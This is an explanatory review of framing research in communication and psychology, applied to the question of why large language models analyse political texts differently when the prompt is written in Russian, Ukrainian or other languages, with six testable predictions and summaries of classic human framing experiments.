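# Media framing research and the shift of LLM political analysis with prompt language

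## What framing is, and why prompt language raises the question

Framing means presenting an issue in a way that makes some considerations stand out and so suggests how to judge it. Since the 1970s, sociologists, psychologists and communication scholars have studied how news reports frame politics and how this affects people's opinions. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now also summarise and analyse political texts for users in many languages, and the language of the prompt may affect how they frame an issue. In *The Language You Ask In*, Smirnov (2026) had an LLM analyse a document from Ukrainian civil society, using prompts of equivalent meaning in Russian and Ukrainian. The Russian answer described civil society actors as illegitimate elites who undermine a democratic mandate, while the Ukrainian answer described them as legitimate participants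 in democratic politics.

The prompt language is the natural language in which a user writes a request. A language-conditioned shift is a difference in a model's political judgement when the prompt language changes but the content is meant to stay the same. Framing research is an obvious place to look for an explanation because it studies how people judge the same political matter differently when only its presentation changes.

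### Entman's definition of a frame

Scholars have never agreed on one definition of framing. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, set out seven from different fields, some of which treat framing as a property of texts and others as a property of minds. One of the most cited definitions comes from Entman (1993), in *Framing*. For Entman, framing consists of selection and salience. A writer selects parts of a situation and makes them prominent, so that the audience is more likely to notice them, find them meaningful or remember them. The selection promotes a particular reading of the situation, which, when complete, defines a problem, identifies its causes, judges those causes morally and proposes a remedy. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American foreign news, which treated certain civil wars abroad as problems, named communist rebels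 as the source, condemned their "atheistic aggression" and recommended US support for the other side.

A short invented item from a local newspaper contains all four functions:

> Shops on Mill Street have lost a third of their customers since the council closed the road to cars in March. The council dismissed the traders' warnings, which was unfair to families who have worked there for decades. It should reopen the road before Christmas.

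The lost customers are the problem, and the council's closure is the cause. The word "unfair" expresses the moral judgement, and reopening the road is the remedy. A rival newspaper could report that injuries to schoolchildren on Mill Street have halved since March, that speeding drivers had caused them, that those drivers had put their own hurry above children's safety, and that the council should close the next road as well. Every factual statement in both reports could be true, but the reports select different facts, so someone who read only one could reasonably reach a conclusion that a reader of the other would reject.

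One sentence can perform several of the four framing functions, many sentences perform none, and a frame may lack one or more of them. What a text leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. Entman observes that in the American debate before the Gulf War of 1991, the news offered two remedies, war soon or sanctions first with war likely later, and journalists did not treat a proposal to negotiate as newsworthy. He also warns against judging a text by counting its positive and negative statements, since a story can contain scattered contrary facts without changing its dominant frame. An LLM can likewise mention arguments from both sides and still organise its whole answer around one side's account of the problem.

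### Equivalence framing and emphasis framing

Researchers use the word "framing" for two different manipulations. In equivalence framing, the speaker gives logically identical information in different words. The standard medical example comes from *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, in which people chose between surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer. Some read that of 100 people who have surgery, 90 live through the post-operative period. Others read that 10 die during surgery or the post-operative period. In both versions, the later survival figures were equivalent and nobody died during radiation therapy. Radiation was preferred by 18% of people when the figures counted survivors and 44% when they counted deaths. Cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to zero evidently seemed a bigger gain than raising the chance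 of survival from 90% to 100%. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients.

In emphasis framing, a speaker stresses some considerations about an issue over others. Druckman's example is a planned rally by the Ku Klux Klan, the American white supremacist group. Whether a report presents the rally as a matter of free speech or public safety can affect people's willingness to permit it. The two versions of the Mill Street story are also emphasis frames.

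The difference matters for deciding whether a change of mind is reasonable. Theories of rational choice assume that two descriptions of the same choice should lead to the same preference, which Tversky and Kahneman call invariance. The surgery result violates invariance, because anyone who understood that 90 survivors and 10 deaths are the same outcome would have no reason to choose differently. Druckman gives the example of an economic programme that people favour when told it brings 95% employment and oppose when told it brings 5% unemployment. They can't sensibly explain the change by saying that avoiding 5% unemployment now matters more to them than securing 95% employment. But someone who turns against the rally after reading about public safety can give a good reason, which is that the risk of violence now seems more important than the right to march. Emphasis framing can still be used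 to manipulate an audience that follows whichever consideration it heard last, but the change in judgement is not irrational in itself.

Some psychologists think people who respond differently to equivalent wordings are less irrational than they may seem. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, argue that listeners may sensibly draw different inferences from logically equivalent statements, depending on which one the speaker chooses. Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, gives the example of a policy that two-thirds of voters support. A politician who says that one-third oppose it states the same fact but probably also hints at a personal view.

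Recent experimental evidence supports this account for at least one kind of sentence. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, gave 597 American adults a report that the two sexes perform equally in mathematics. Half read that girls do just as well as boys, which treats boys as the standard, and half read that boys do just as well as girls. Participants then said which sex was naturally more skilled. Most listed one of these sentences as an influence on their judgement, and of those, 51% chose boys after the first wording and 29% after the second. Among the rest, the figures were 77% and 35%. People who did better on a separate test of what such sentences imply were also more likely to choose the sex their version treated as the standard. This is only a correlation between individuals, and people can correctly infer a speaker's belief even when that belief is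 false, but it suggests that some effects of "equivalent" wordings come from skilled listening rather than carelessness.

Media research has mostly studied emphasis frames, which made up about nine in ten of the frames in a review of political framing experiments that Brugman summarises. Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar (2016), in *The End of Framing as we Know it*, regard this as a mistake. They argue that equivalence framing varies how a speaker presents a piece of information, while emphasis framing varies the information itself, so an apparent effect of emphasis framing may only show that one message contained the better argument. They find Entman's definition too loose for the same reason, since almost any difference between two texts could count as a difference in framing. Brugman replies that politicians and journalists seldom confine themselves to logically equivalent statements,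 so experiments on emphasis come closer to real political debate.

A change of prompt language resembles both kinds of framing in this dispute. A faithful translation looks like the purest equivalence framing, since it makes the same request in other words, but the two answers that Smirnov obtained differed as emphasis frames do, in how they defined the problem and whom they blamed. Equivalence is hard to guarantee even within one language. In American surveys of the 1970s that Druckman cites, 44 to 48% of respondents would "not allow" a Communist to give a speech, but only about 22% would "forbid" it, although most people would accept that the two mean the same thing. A translator choosing between two such verbs may change the result without changing the literal meaning. The language of a request may also leak information in Sher and McKenzie's sense, because it gives clues about who is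 asking and where that person lives.

### Texts, minds and newsrooms

Druckman separates frames in communication, which are the words, images and emphases that a speaker uses, from frames in thought, which are what a person takes to be relevant to a situation. A framing effect occurs when frames in communication change frames in thought and, through them, a judgement. For example, a majority of Americans supported the rights of people with AIDS when a survey question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when the question stressed public health. Entman notes that someone with firm views on civil liberties might reject mandatory testing however the question was worded, so finding a frame in a text does not establish that the text influenced anyone. He adds that frames also exist in a culture, as the ones that most members of a social group share and commonly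 use.

Research on media frames has two branches. One studies frame building, which is how journalists and their surroundings produce the frames found in news. Its explanations include the political system in which a newspaper works, the newspaper's own leanings and routines, its dealings with governments and interest groups, and the time since an event. Frames can also change with the strategies of political camps. For example, American opponents of affirmative action moved over the years from asking whether Black Americans deserved special treatment to asking whether the policy was unfair to whites. The other branch takes the frame as given and measures its effect on audiences, usually in experiments.

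An LLM belongs to both branches because it receives a prompt, as an audience receives a news report, and writes a text with frames of its own, as a journalist does. Researchers can examine the frames in that text directly. It is much harder to determine whether anything inside the model corresponds to a frame in thought, but studies of political judgement in LLMs can largely do without an answer. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, defines a model's ideology as a relatively stable pattern in the positions it expresses under repeated questioning, and does not claim that the mechanisms resemble those in voters. A model's stance can also be defined by its answers, as the side of a political question that an answer favours and how strongly it favours it.

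### What a multilingual LLM is

Developers build an LLM in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, which for most large models includes many languages. In post-training, developers shape how the model answers users, for example by training it on sample answers and people's ratings of its replies. Either stage could give a model different political tendencies in different languages. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) points out that training data differ between languages in volume, framing conventions and institutional vocabulary, as does the supervision that follows pretraining. To separate the effects of the two stages, researchers can compare a model before and after post-training, as Bladon and Bent (2026) did with seven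 models in *It's the humans, not the data*.

Chance also affects what a model writes. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are picked. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers on two runs, so comparing one answer in Russian with one in Ukrainian is not enough to show that language caused the difference. To account for this, Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested each combination of model and language four times. They gave five models the 62 statements of the Political Compass, a questionnaire with an economic and a social axis, in English, Spanish and French. They submitted each statement separately so that earlier answers could not affect later ones. Four runs give only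 a rough idea of how much answers vary by chance, but they make it possible to compare the differences between languages with the differences between runs.

A model's answers can also differ between languages without leaning in any political direction. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), eight models answered the same yes-or-no vote questions in German, French, Italian and Romansh. Command A gave the same answer in all four languages on only 77.1% of the votes, yet statistical tests found no significant lean towards yes or no between any two languages. These differences may have been largely noise, though the tests could also have missed a modest lean.

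The prompt, the document and the answer can each be in a different language. A user might ask in Ukrainian for a Polish summary of an English report. Models usually reply in the language of the request, so an experimenter who changes only the prompt's language tends to change the answer's language too. A shift in framing could then come from how the model processes the request or from the conventions of the language in which it writes.

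### The question and the evidence for it

The shift does not appear everywhere. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (Weeber, Ceron and Padó, 2026) found that models' political opinions largely carry over between English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. On the four-language votes, GPT-5.4 answered consistently 97.9% of the time, and a model from the French company Mistral did so 50.0% of the time. *Polyglots or Multitudes?* (2026), which tested more than thirty models, found language-specific behaviour on some value-laden questions but not on others. Any explanation has to account for the stable cases as well as Smirnov's.

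The question is how far framing research, which concerns people and news, explains what an LLM does when the prompt language changes. Experiments on people indicate how much a frame can move a judgement within one language, and under what conditions. Other experiments ask bilingual people the same questions in each of their languages, which tests whether such a shift is peculiar to machines. With LLMs, researchers have varied the wording, the named source and the supposed user while keeping the language fixed, and have varied the prompt language while keeping the document fixed. Audits that put the same questions to many models in many languages can establish how common the shift is and its direction. Studies of training data offer evidence about where the shift comes from, much as studies of newsrooms do for frames in the press.

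## What framing theory predicts when only the language changes

Researchers developed framing theory for people who follow the news, mostly in one language, so anyone applying it to an LLM must first work out what it predicts. The two halves of the literature, on framing effects and on frame building, can give opposite predictions when the prompt language changes.

### How a frame changes a judgement

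A consideration is any belief or value that bears on a judgement. Someone deciding whether charities should be free to take money from abroad might think of foreign interference, freedom of association, or a clinic that a foreign donor paid for. A consideration affects the decision only if it is available (the person has it in memory), accessible (it comes to mind readily) and applicable (it fits the matter being judged). Many people know what freedom of association is but wouldn't think of it here unless somebody brought it up, so it is available to them but not accessible. A tune they have been humming all day is accessible but not applicable.

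*Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming* (Scheufele and Tewksbury, 2007) uses a 1997 model by Price and Tewksbury to separate framing from two other effects of the news. In agenda setting, heavy coverage of an issue makes people regard it as important. In priming, coverage of an issue makes people judge political leaders by their record on it. Both effects work through accessibility, because people rely on what comes to mind most easily. Framing works mainly through applicability. For example, a news report might suggest that tax policy is best judged by its effect on unemployment. Readers who accept this connection then apply their views on unemployment to tax policy. The frame will fail with readers who know nothing about unemployment, unless the report tells them enough about it.

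The two mechanisms should differ in how long they last. An issue becomes less accessible as other issues replace it in the news, but someone who has come to see unemployment as relevant to taxes will probably keep doing so until they find a reason not to. In practice the mechanisms overlap. People are more likely to use an applicable consideration when it is also accessible, and they seldom use an inapplicable one, however accessible it is. Accessibility can be temporary, after a recent cue, or chronic, after long exposure.

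McLeod, Choung and colleagues (2022) note in *Navigating a Diverse Paradigm* that researchers usually assume accessibility and applicability rather than measure them. Several experiments have instead measured how important people find each consideration. After reading a framed message, people tend to rate the considerations it stressed as more important, and this affects their opinions. For instance, when a message describes people on welfare as undeserving of special treatment, readers base their views on welfare more on beliefs about individual causes of poverty, such as lack of effort. Making an issue more accessible did not have this effect on its own.

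### Weights and values

In *Framing Theory*, a review from 2007, the political scientists Chong and Druckman express this idea with a formula from psychology, the expectancy-value model:

attitude = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Each value v is how favourably the person rates the object on one consideration. Each weight w is how much that consideration counts in the overall judgement, and the weights add up to 1. In this model, a frame changes the weights.

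Suppose a reader believes that a civil society organisation is a watchdog that exposes corruption, which the reader values at +2, and that it is unelected, which the reader values at −2. After an article about corruption, the reader gives "watchdog" a weight of 0.7 and "unelected" a weight of 0.3. The attitude is (0.7 × 2) + (0.3 × −2) = +0.8, which is mildly favourable. An article about democratic mandates might swap the weights, making the attitude (0.3 × 2) + (0.7 × −2) = −0.8. The reader has gone from supporting the organisation to opposing it without changing either belief or the value placed on it.

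Ordinary persuasion changes the values or the beliefs. If the reader learns that the organisation invented its corruption findings, the value of "watchdog" might fall from +2 to 0. With the original weights, the attitude would drop from +0.8 to −0.6. A new belief, such as that a foreign government funds the organisation, would add another term to the sum.

Since the weights in the formula add up to 1, the attitude always lies between the lowest value and the highest. Changing the emphasis can therefore turn people against something only if they already see something wrong with it. A second reader might count the organisation's unelected status as a slight advantage, worth +1, because it keeps the organisation out of party politics. Swapping the weights would then lower this reader's attitude only from 1.7 to 1.3. With two considerations, the change equals the shift in weight multiplied by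 the gap between the values, which is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for the first reader and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for the second.

Real messages rarely change only the weight people give to each consideration. McLeod and colleagues report that emphasis frames can also change what people believe, particularly when the two versions of a message contain different information. An article that stresses the environmental damage from offshore drilling may leave readers more convinced that drilling harms the sea and more inclined to treat that harm as decisive. Researchers who measure only the final opinion can't tell how much each change contributed.

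### How broad the term should be

This overlap with persuasion is one reason some scholars want to narrow the term. Scheufele and Tewksbury had already complained that many studies confuse framing with content. Cacciatore and colleagues would drop the unqualified word "framing" and concentrate research on equivalence frames, including visual ones. They argue that accessibility and applicability affect different people. Reading about a nuclear disarmament treaty will make the topic more accessible to almost everyone, but a frame should work only on readers who already have a matching schema, an organised body of knowledge they use to interpret new information. If researchers count both effects as framing, they will overestimate how common and powerful framing is.

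Other scholars would merge framing into agenda-setting theory. McCombs, a founder of agenda-setting research, treats framing as a refined form of agenda setting that makes some aspects of an issue more prominent than others. Scheufele (2000) replied that agenda setting, priming and framing rest on different premises, and that combining them for simplicity would be a mistake.

Defenders of emphasis framing answer that outside the laboratory, a frame largely determines which facts a writer includes. McLeod and colleagues imagine two journalists at a protest outside city hall. One covers it as a policy debate and explains what the protesters want, while the other covers it as a riot and describes clashes and arrests. An experimenter who gave both stories the same facts would remove much of what makes the frames effective, which McLeod and colleagues call "defanging the frame". They also cite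 a meta-analysis in which equivalence and emphasis frames had effects of similar size. This counts against the charge that emphasis studies exaggerate the power of framing. But it does not show that the two kinds of effect have the same cause, since a better argument might happen to change opinions about as much as a different wording does.

Equivalence frames may not perfectly separate wording from content either. In a well-known problem by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people, and the experimenters describe the same programme either by the 200 people it will save or by the 400 who will die. Some critics point out that the first description doesn't mention what happens to the other 400. Brugman grants that results on equivalence frames are easier to compare across issues, because almost any political issue involves numbers that a speaker can present in two ways. But Brugman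 recommends studying both kinds of frame and always stating which kind a study uses.

When only the prompt language changes, the narrow definition of framing covers the translated request but not most of the differences between the two answers. The broad definition covers those differences too, but risks being circular. If any difference in emphasis counts as a difference in framing, then framing "explains" every shift simply because the word describes it. To be useful, the theory has to rule out some results an experiment could find.

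### How frames get into the news

The other half of the literature studies why journalists choose the frames they do. Scheufele and Tewksbury point out that journalists have limited space and airtime, and a frame that fits what the audience already knows makes a complicated issue such as stem cell research easier to explain. Journalists who choose such a frame, which researchers say resonates with the culture, often don't mean to slant the story. According to Cacciatore and colleagues, journalists also learn about new issues largely through the frames others are already using, which helps explain why coverage of an issue is often uniform. The public can also influence the press. In one study that Scheufele and Tewksbury introduce, the way the public framed politically charged issues substantially affected the news.

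Official sources also influence framing, and one side's officials can define the problem even when a newspaper quotes both sides. The Cairo Review's *Nuclear Narratives* reports that newspapers covering the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme relied heavily on governments for information. Iranian officials made up 23% of the government sources, but coverage of the 2009 Geneva negotiations still concentrated on the outcome that American and Western European officials considered acceptable, which was Iranian concessions.

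Entman's comparison of two airliner disasters, first published in 1991, is the standard example of national interest shaping news frames. In September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean Air Lines (KAL) Boeing 747 with 269 people aboard. In July 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290. The thesis *MH17 Incident* summarises Entman's comparison as showing that American media overwhelmingly presented the Soviet attack as "murder" and the American one as a "technical glitch". In Entman's terms, the first frame attributed the attack to the character of the Soviet state and called for condemnation, while the second attributed it to equipment and procedure and called for repairs.

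Some of the difference in coverage may reflect real differences between the two events. The crew of the Vincennes had mistaken the airliner for a fighter jet. But much of what was reported came from the government whose ship had fired. According to The Nation's *How the US Media Demonizes Iran*, the United States first claimed that the ship was in international waters and that the airliner was descending towards it, and later admitted that neither was true. Journalists who relied on those statements would have had good reason to write about an understandable error. National interest and dependence on official sources can therefore produce the same frame, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

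Entman studied the media of one country, but coverage of the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, which killed 298 people, allows a comparison between languages. Kiel (2015) analysed Dutch, Russian and American newspapers and found that Russian and Western papers framed the disaster in conflicting ways. Each side drew on long-standing public narratives about the other to arouse moral outrage against the country it held responsible. Someone who read only Russian newspapers would have learned a different account of who was to blame from someone who read only Dutch ones, and a collection of texts in the two languages would contain the same disagreement.

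### Where the frame is when an LLM answers

To apply the theory to an LLM, one has to decide what counts as the frame. There are at least three candidates, and they lead to different expectations about the effect of changing the language.

The simplest way to apply framing theory is to treat the model as an audience and the frame as whatever the prompt and any attached document stress. A request to analyse "the activities of these unelected groups" contains a frame, while a request to analyse "this document" contains little or no framing. On this view, the prompt language matters only if the translation changes the emphasis. An LLM differs from a human reader in that its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, normally stay fixed while people use it. A frame in a prompt can influence the rest of that conversation, but a new conversation starts without it unless the software carries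 something over.

If the model is more like a journalist, the frame is in the answer. The influences on newsrooms have rough counterparts for an LLM, although it has no country to defend. Its developers set rules for how it should write about politics, much as an editor does. The supplied document and the training texts serve as its sources. The language of the request suggests who will read the answer, and an answer in Russian may use frames familiar to Russian readers for the same reason that a journalist in Moscow would. If this comparison is right, the shift should depend heavily on the language in which the model writes. An experimenter could test this by asking a question in Russian, requesting the answer in Ukrainian, and checking which language the framing follows.

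The third possible comparison is with a reader who has followed one country's press for years. Certain considerations come to this reader's mind whenever the topic comes up, even if the question isn't framed. An LLM's frames likewise come from its training texts, but these include the press of many countries. It is closer to a bilingual person who read one set of newspapers in Russian and another in Ukrainian, and for whom each language brings back what they read in it. The trained parameters make certain considerations chronically accessible, and the prompt language is a temporary cue that determines which of them affect the answer. By this comparison, the contents of the training data matter, including how much state media they contain.

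These comparisons can all apply to the same answer. A model may respond to a loaded word in the prompt, write for the audience that the language suggests and reproduce what it learned from that language's newspapers. The comparisons are useful because each leads to a different experiment, such as changing the wording of the prompt, the language of the answer or the training data.

### Six predictions

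The table below lists six predictions about how an LLM's political analysis shifts when only the prompt language changes. Each is listed with the half of the literature behind it and a result that would count against it.

| Prediction | Expected result | Main origin | Result against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, weights and not facts | Answers in two languages agree on the facts and differ in what they stress | Framing effects | The model affirms a fact in one language and denies it in the other |
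| 2, direction | The shift goes towards the frames common in the media of the prompt language | Frame building | The shift has no relation to those frames, or goes against them |
| 3, competition | Supplying opposing frames together shrinks the shift | Framing effects | The shift stays as large or grows |
| 4, source | A frame moves judgement more when its source is trusted | Framing effects | Trusted and distrusted sources have the same effect |
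| 5, firm attitudes | The shift is smaller where the model already holds a firm position | Framing effects | The shift is just as large on those questions |
| 6, no frame and no effect | A faithful translation of a neutral prompt leaves the judgement unchanged | Framing effects | A neutral prompt reliably produces different judgements in two languages |

Prediction 1 follows from the expectancy-value formula, in which a frame changes the weights but not the beliefs. An answer may omit a fact because either one has changed, so a test has to distinguish the two. Suppose a model's Russian analysis never mentions that an organisation exposed corruption. If the model confirms the fact when asked directly in Russian, the omission was a matter of emphasis. If it denies the fact in Russian but affirms it in Ukrainian, the two languages give access to different beliefs, and persuasion or ignorance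 is a better comparison than framing. This could easily happen if the fact appears in the training data in only one language.

Prediction 2, about the direction of the shift, combines frame building with chronic accessibility. If newspapers in a language repeatedly connect an issue with certain considerations, a model that learned from them should bring up those considerations when prompted in that language. To test this, researchers need to know how the relevant media frame the issue before looking at the model's answers. Otherwise they can find a matching newspaper for almost any result. Languages also don't correspond neatly to countries or political positions. Some twenty countries have a national press in Spanish, and people write in Russian both for and against the Kremlin. The prediction is therefore clearest where one set of frames dominates a language, and it gives little guidance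 where the language's media are divided.

Prediction 3 concerns what happens when a reader meets both sides. *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, by Chong and Druckman, sets out a theory in which the size of a framing effect depends on the audience, the messages and how much the messages compete. Under the formula, competition might narrow the gap between languages. Suppose a model gives "watchdog" a weight of 0.7 in Ukrainian and 0.3 in Russian. With the values from the earlier example, its attitudes are +0.8 and −0.8, a gap of 1.6. A prompt that presents both arguments in both languages might bring the weights to 0.55 and 0.45. The attitudes would then be +0.2 and −0.2, and the gap would fall to 0.4. These numbers are invented, and the result depends on the arguments being about equally strong. If one argument is strong and the other weak, both answers could move towards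 the stronger side.

Prediction 4 is based on the idea that people are more willing to accept that a consideration matters when they hear it from someone they trust. It isn't obvious what trust means for an LLM, but researchers can ask a model to rate the trustworthiness of several news outlets, attribute the same passage to each, and check whether the passage has more influence when the rating is higher. The ratings may depend on the prompt language. A model that rates a Russian state broadcaster higher in Russian than in English could give different answers in the two languages about a passage attributed to that broadcaster, even if it treated unattributed text the same way in both.

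Two reasons support Prediction 5. One is arithmetical, since a person's opinion can't shift much when all their considerations point the same way, as with the second reader of the invented article. The other is that people with strong attitudes tend to argue against messages that conflict with them. An LLM's position might be firm because its training texts largely agree or because its developers trained it to give that answer. Researchers need to measure this firmness within one language, for instance by asking the same question many times in different words. If they call a position firm because it stays the same across languages, the prediction becomes true by definition.

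Prediction 6 is the strictest. Framing experiments give people different messages and attribute differences in their judgements to differences in presentation, so when the presentation is the same, there is nothing to cause an effect. A faithful translation of "Summarise this document and assess its main claims" adds no emphasis, so the model's assessment should be the same apart from random variation between runs.

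### Where Predictions 2 and 6 conflict

Suppose an experimenter submits that neutral request in Russian and in Ukrainian, with the same document about civil society. Prediction 6 implies that the two judgements will agree, because neither request contains a frame. Prediction 2 implies that they will differ, because the Russian and Ukrainian media have framed the subject differently and the language of the request activates those frames. The predictions conflict because Prediction 6 is based on frames in the prompt, as it would be for a human audience, while Prediction 2 is based on frames in what the model learned or in how it writes for a particular public.

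An experiment can distinguish between Predictions 2 and 6 only if the media in the two languages frame the topic differently, because under both predictions answers stay stable where the framing agrees. If the framing differs and the answers still stay the same, that would count against Prediction 2. Answers that move towards the local press, as they seem to in Smirnov's Russian and Ukrainian comparison, would count against Prediction 6. Answers that differ consistently but match neither press would count against both predictions and suggest a flaw in the translation or a model that understands one of the languages poorly.

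Someone could defend Prediction 6 by saying that no request is neutral, since even a perfect translation reveals something about the user. Researchers can test this defence by stating in both prompts who the user is and where they live. If the shift came from the model's inferences about the user, it should shrink when the prompts supply those details. Without such a test, the defence would make Prediction 6 worthless, because any shift could count as evidence that the prompt contained a frame.

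## Experiments on how framing changes people's political judgement

These predictions matter only if a frame can noticeably change a judgement. Researchers have measured this in people since about 1980, nearly always within one language. They randomly assign participants to groups, give each group a different version of a message or question, and compare the answers. Because assignment is random, a reliable difference between the groups must come from the message, but it is harder to find out which part of the message caused it.

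### The disease problem

The disease problem comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). Students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia imagined that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes. One group of 152 students read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another 155 students read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme.

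Both programmes save 200 people on average, so neither is better by that measure. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the reversal to how people respond to gains and losses. Saving the first 200 people feels like a bigger gain than saving 200 more when 400 are already safe, and the first 200 deaths likewise feel like a bigger loss than 200 more after 400 have died. Suppose, for illustration, that the feeling grows with the square root of the number of lives. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth √200, or about 14, while a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth √600 ÷ 3, or about 8, so the certain option looks better. When the same options are described as deaths, losing 400 people for certain feels like −√400, or −20, while a two-thirds chance of losing 600 feels like about −16, so the gamble looks better.

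Later studies confirmed the effect but mostly found it to be smaller. Researchers usually express its size as Cohen's d, the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the disease problem with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found a d of about 0.6, roughly half the 1.13 they calculated for the original. Kühberger (1998) pooled 136 papers on risky choices framed as gains or losses, with nearly 30,000 participants, and found a small to moderate effect.

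Some of the effect may depend on how readers interpret the numbers. In *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?*, Mandel (2014) found that many people understood "200 people will be saved" as at least 200, which makes choosing the certain programme reasonable. When the text said that exactly 200 people would be saved or exactly 400 would die, the framing effect disappeared. The standard example of logically identical descriptions may therefore have given its two groups different information.

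The disease problem also has little to do with politics, since no party or group stands to gain from either programme. Sahn, Stoker and Lerman point out that political scientists have hardly ever tested equivalence framing on actual social problems and the policies meant to solve them. One exception is research on whether people believe official figures. Earlier studies found that people judged statistics to be truer when they were worded negatively rather than positively. In *Trusting the Facts*, Lindgren, Lindholm and colleagues (2022) confirmed this bias in a survey experiment but found that its effect varied, particularly with people's existing opinions. This suggests that on political subjects, people don't respond to the wording alone.

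### "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor"

Wording had a larger effect, on a real policy, in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. It asks whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on various problems. From 1984 to 1986, the survey asked some respondents about "welfare" and others, chosen at random, about "assistance to the poor". *The Effect of Question Wording on Public Support for Government Spending* (Rasinski, 1989) reports that each year, 20% to 25% of those asked about welfare said the country spent too little on it, compared with 63% to 65% of those asked about assistance to the poor.

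A difference of about 40 percentage points is very large for a change of a few words. It is also more convincing than most laboratory results, because the respondents were a national sample answering a question that politicians argue about. Rasinski found smaller differences for other subjects. For example, more people supported increased spending on "halting the rising crime rate" than on "law enforcement".

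Whether this counts as equivalence framing depends on what the words mean to respondents. In *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter*, Smith (1987) found that "welfare" produced more negative and less generous answers in every context examined. Smith also concluded that the two terms evoke slightly different ideas, with "welfare" bringing to mind waste and bureaucracy. On this account, the two groups were thinking about different aspects of the same programmes.

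Huber and Paris (2013) found in *Assessing the Programmatic Equivalence Assumption In Question Wording Experiments* that Americans associate "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" with partly different kinds of help, and that "assistance to the poor" is more likely to make them think of things like food banks and homeless shelters. A person who supports food banks and opposes cash benefits could therefore answer the two questions differently without being inconsistent.

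"Welfare" raises the same difficulty for translators as "forbid" and "not allow". The American result shows that the choice of term can have a larger effect than most of those researchers find when they compare whole newspaper articles. Anyone who compares answers in two languages should therefore try more than one translation of each important term.

### News of a Ku Klux Klan rally

The standard experiment on emphasis framing is *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance* (Nelson, Clawson and Oxley, 1997). Participants watched one of two local television reports about a Klan rally. One presented the rally as a matter of free speech, and the other as a disruption of public order. Participants who watched the free speech report were more tolerant of the Klan.

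The experiment also found that the reports changed how important participants considered public order, which is a weight in the expectancy-value formula, and that this in turn affected their tolerance. The researchers found no change in how readily participants thought of public order relative to free speech. Two television reports can also differ in their pictures, interviews and tone, any of which might have influenced viewers. A second experiment therefore used written stories on a simulated electronic news service, where such differences are easier to control, and found the same effect.

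A single phrase can have a similar effect in a survey. Sniderman and Theriault (2004), in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, asked whether an extremist group should be allowed to hold a rally. 85% said yes when the question began by mentioning the importance of free speech, compared with 45% when it began by mentioning the risk of violence. Most adults already know that free speech matters and that extremist rallies can turn violent, so respondents learned little from the wording except which consideration the interviewer thought relevant. Some may simply have followed that hint.

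### Who presents the frame

In *On the Limits of Framing Effects* (2001), Druckman gave participants articles about a Klan rally that stressed either free speech or public safety, and attributed them to either the New York Times or the National Enquirer, a tabloid known for celebrity gossip. Another experiment framed the issue of government help for the poor and named as the source either Colin Powell, a respected general, or Jerry Springer, the host of a rowdy television talk show. The frames changed opinions when attributed to the Times or Powell but had no significant effect when attributed to the Enquirer or Springer.

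Participants in these experiments seem to have treated a credible source's emphasis as advice about what mattered. If the Klan article had worked only by making readers think about public safety, it should have worked under either newspaper's name. The results therefore contradict the idea that frames influence people without their noticing. They are one reason Druckman concludes more broadly that people use frames competently and with good reasoning, with some isolated exceptions.

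Trust also depends on the reader. *Who Said What?* (Hartman and Weber, 2009) examined whether frames work better when the speaker and listener share a political identity. It concluded that this match is important, but the evidence was mixed when people received competing frames at the same time. When a conservative hears a liberal frame from a liberal and a conservative frame from a conservative, the speaker's identity and the frame's content both favour the conservative side, so it is hard to tell how much the arguments contributed.

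### Opposing frames and strong frames

Participants in most early experiments read only one side of the argument, which seldom happens in a contested political debate. Sniderman and Theriault gave some participants both sides. In their experiment on government spending on the poor, one frame stressed that the money would give poor people a chance to get ahead, and the other stressed that it might mean higher taxes. People who received a single frame tended to move towards it, including some whose general political principles supported the opposite side. People who received both were more likely to choose the side that agreed with their principles. Competing frames thus helped people with different values reach different conclusions, instead of simply moving everyone to the middle.

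Chong and Druckman's *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007) found that the quality of competing frames also matters. One of its experiments asked adults and students about a proposal to limit urban growth. The researchers had first asked other people which arguments they found effective. Protecting open space was a strong argument for the proposal, and economic cost was a strong argument against it. A weaker argument for it was that limits would build stronger communities, and a weaker one against it was that ordinary voters lacked the knowledge to decide the matter.

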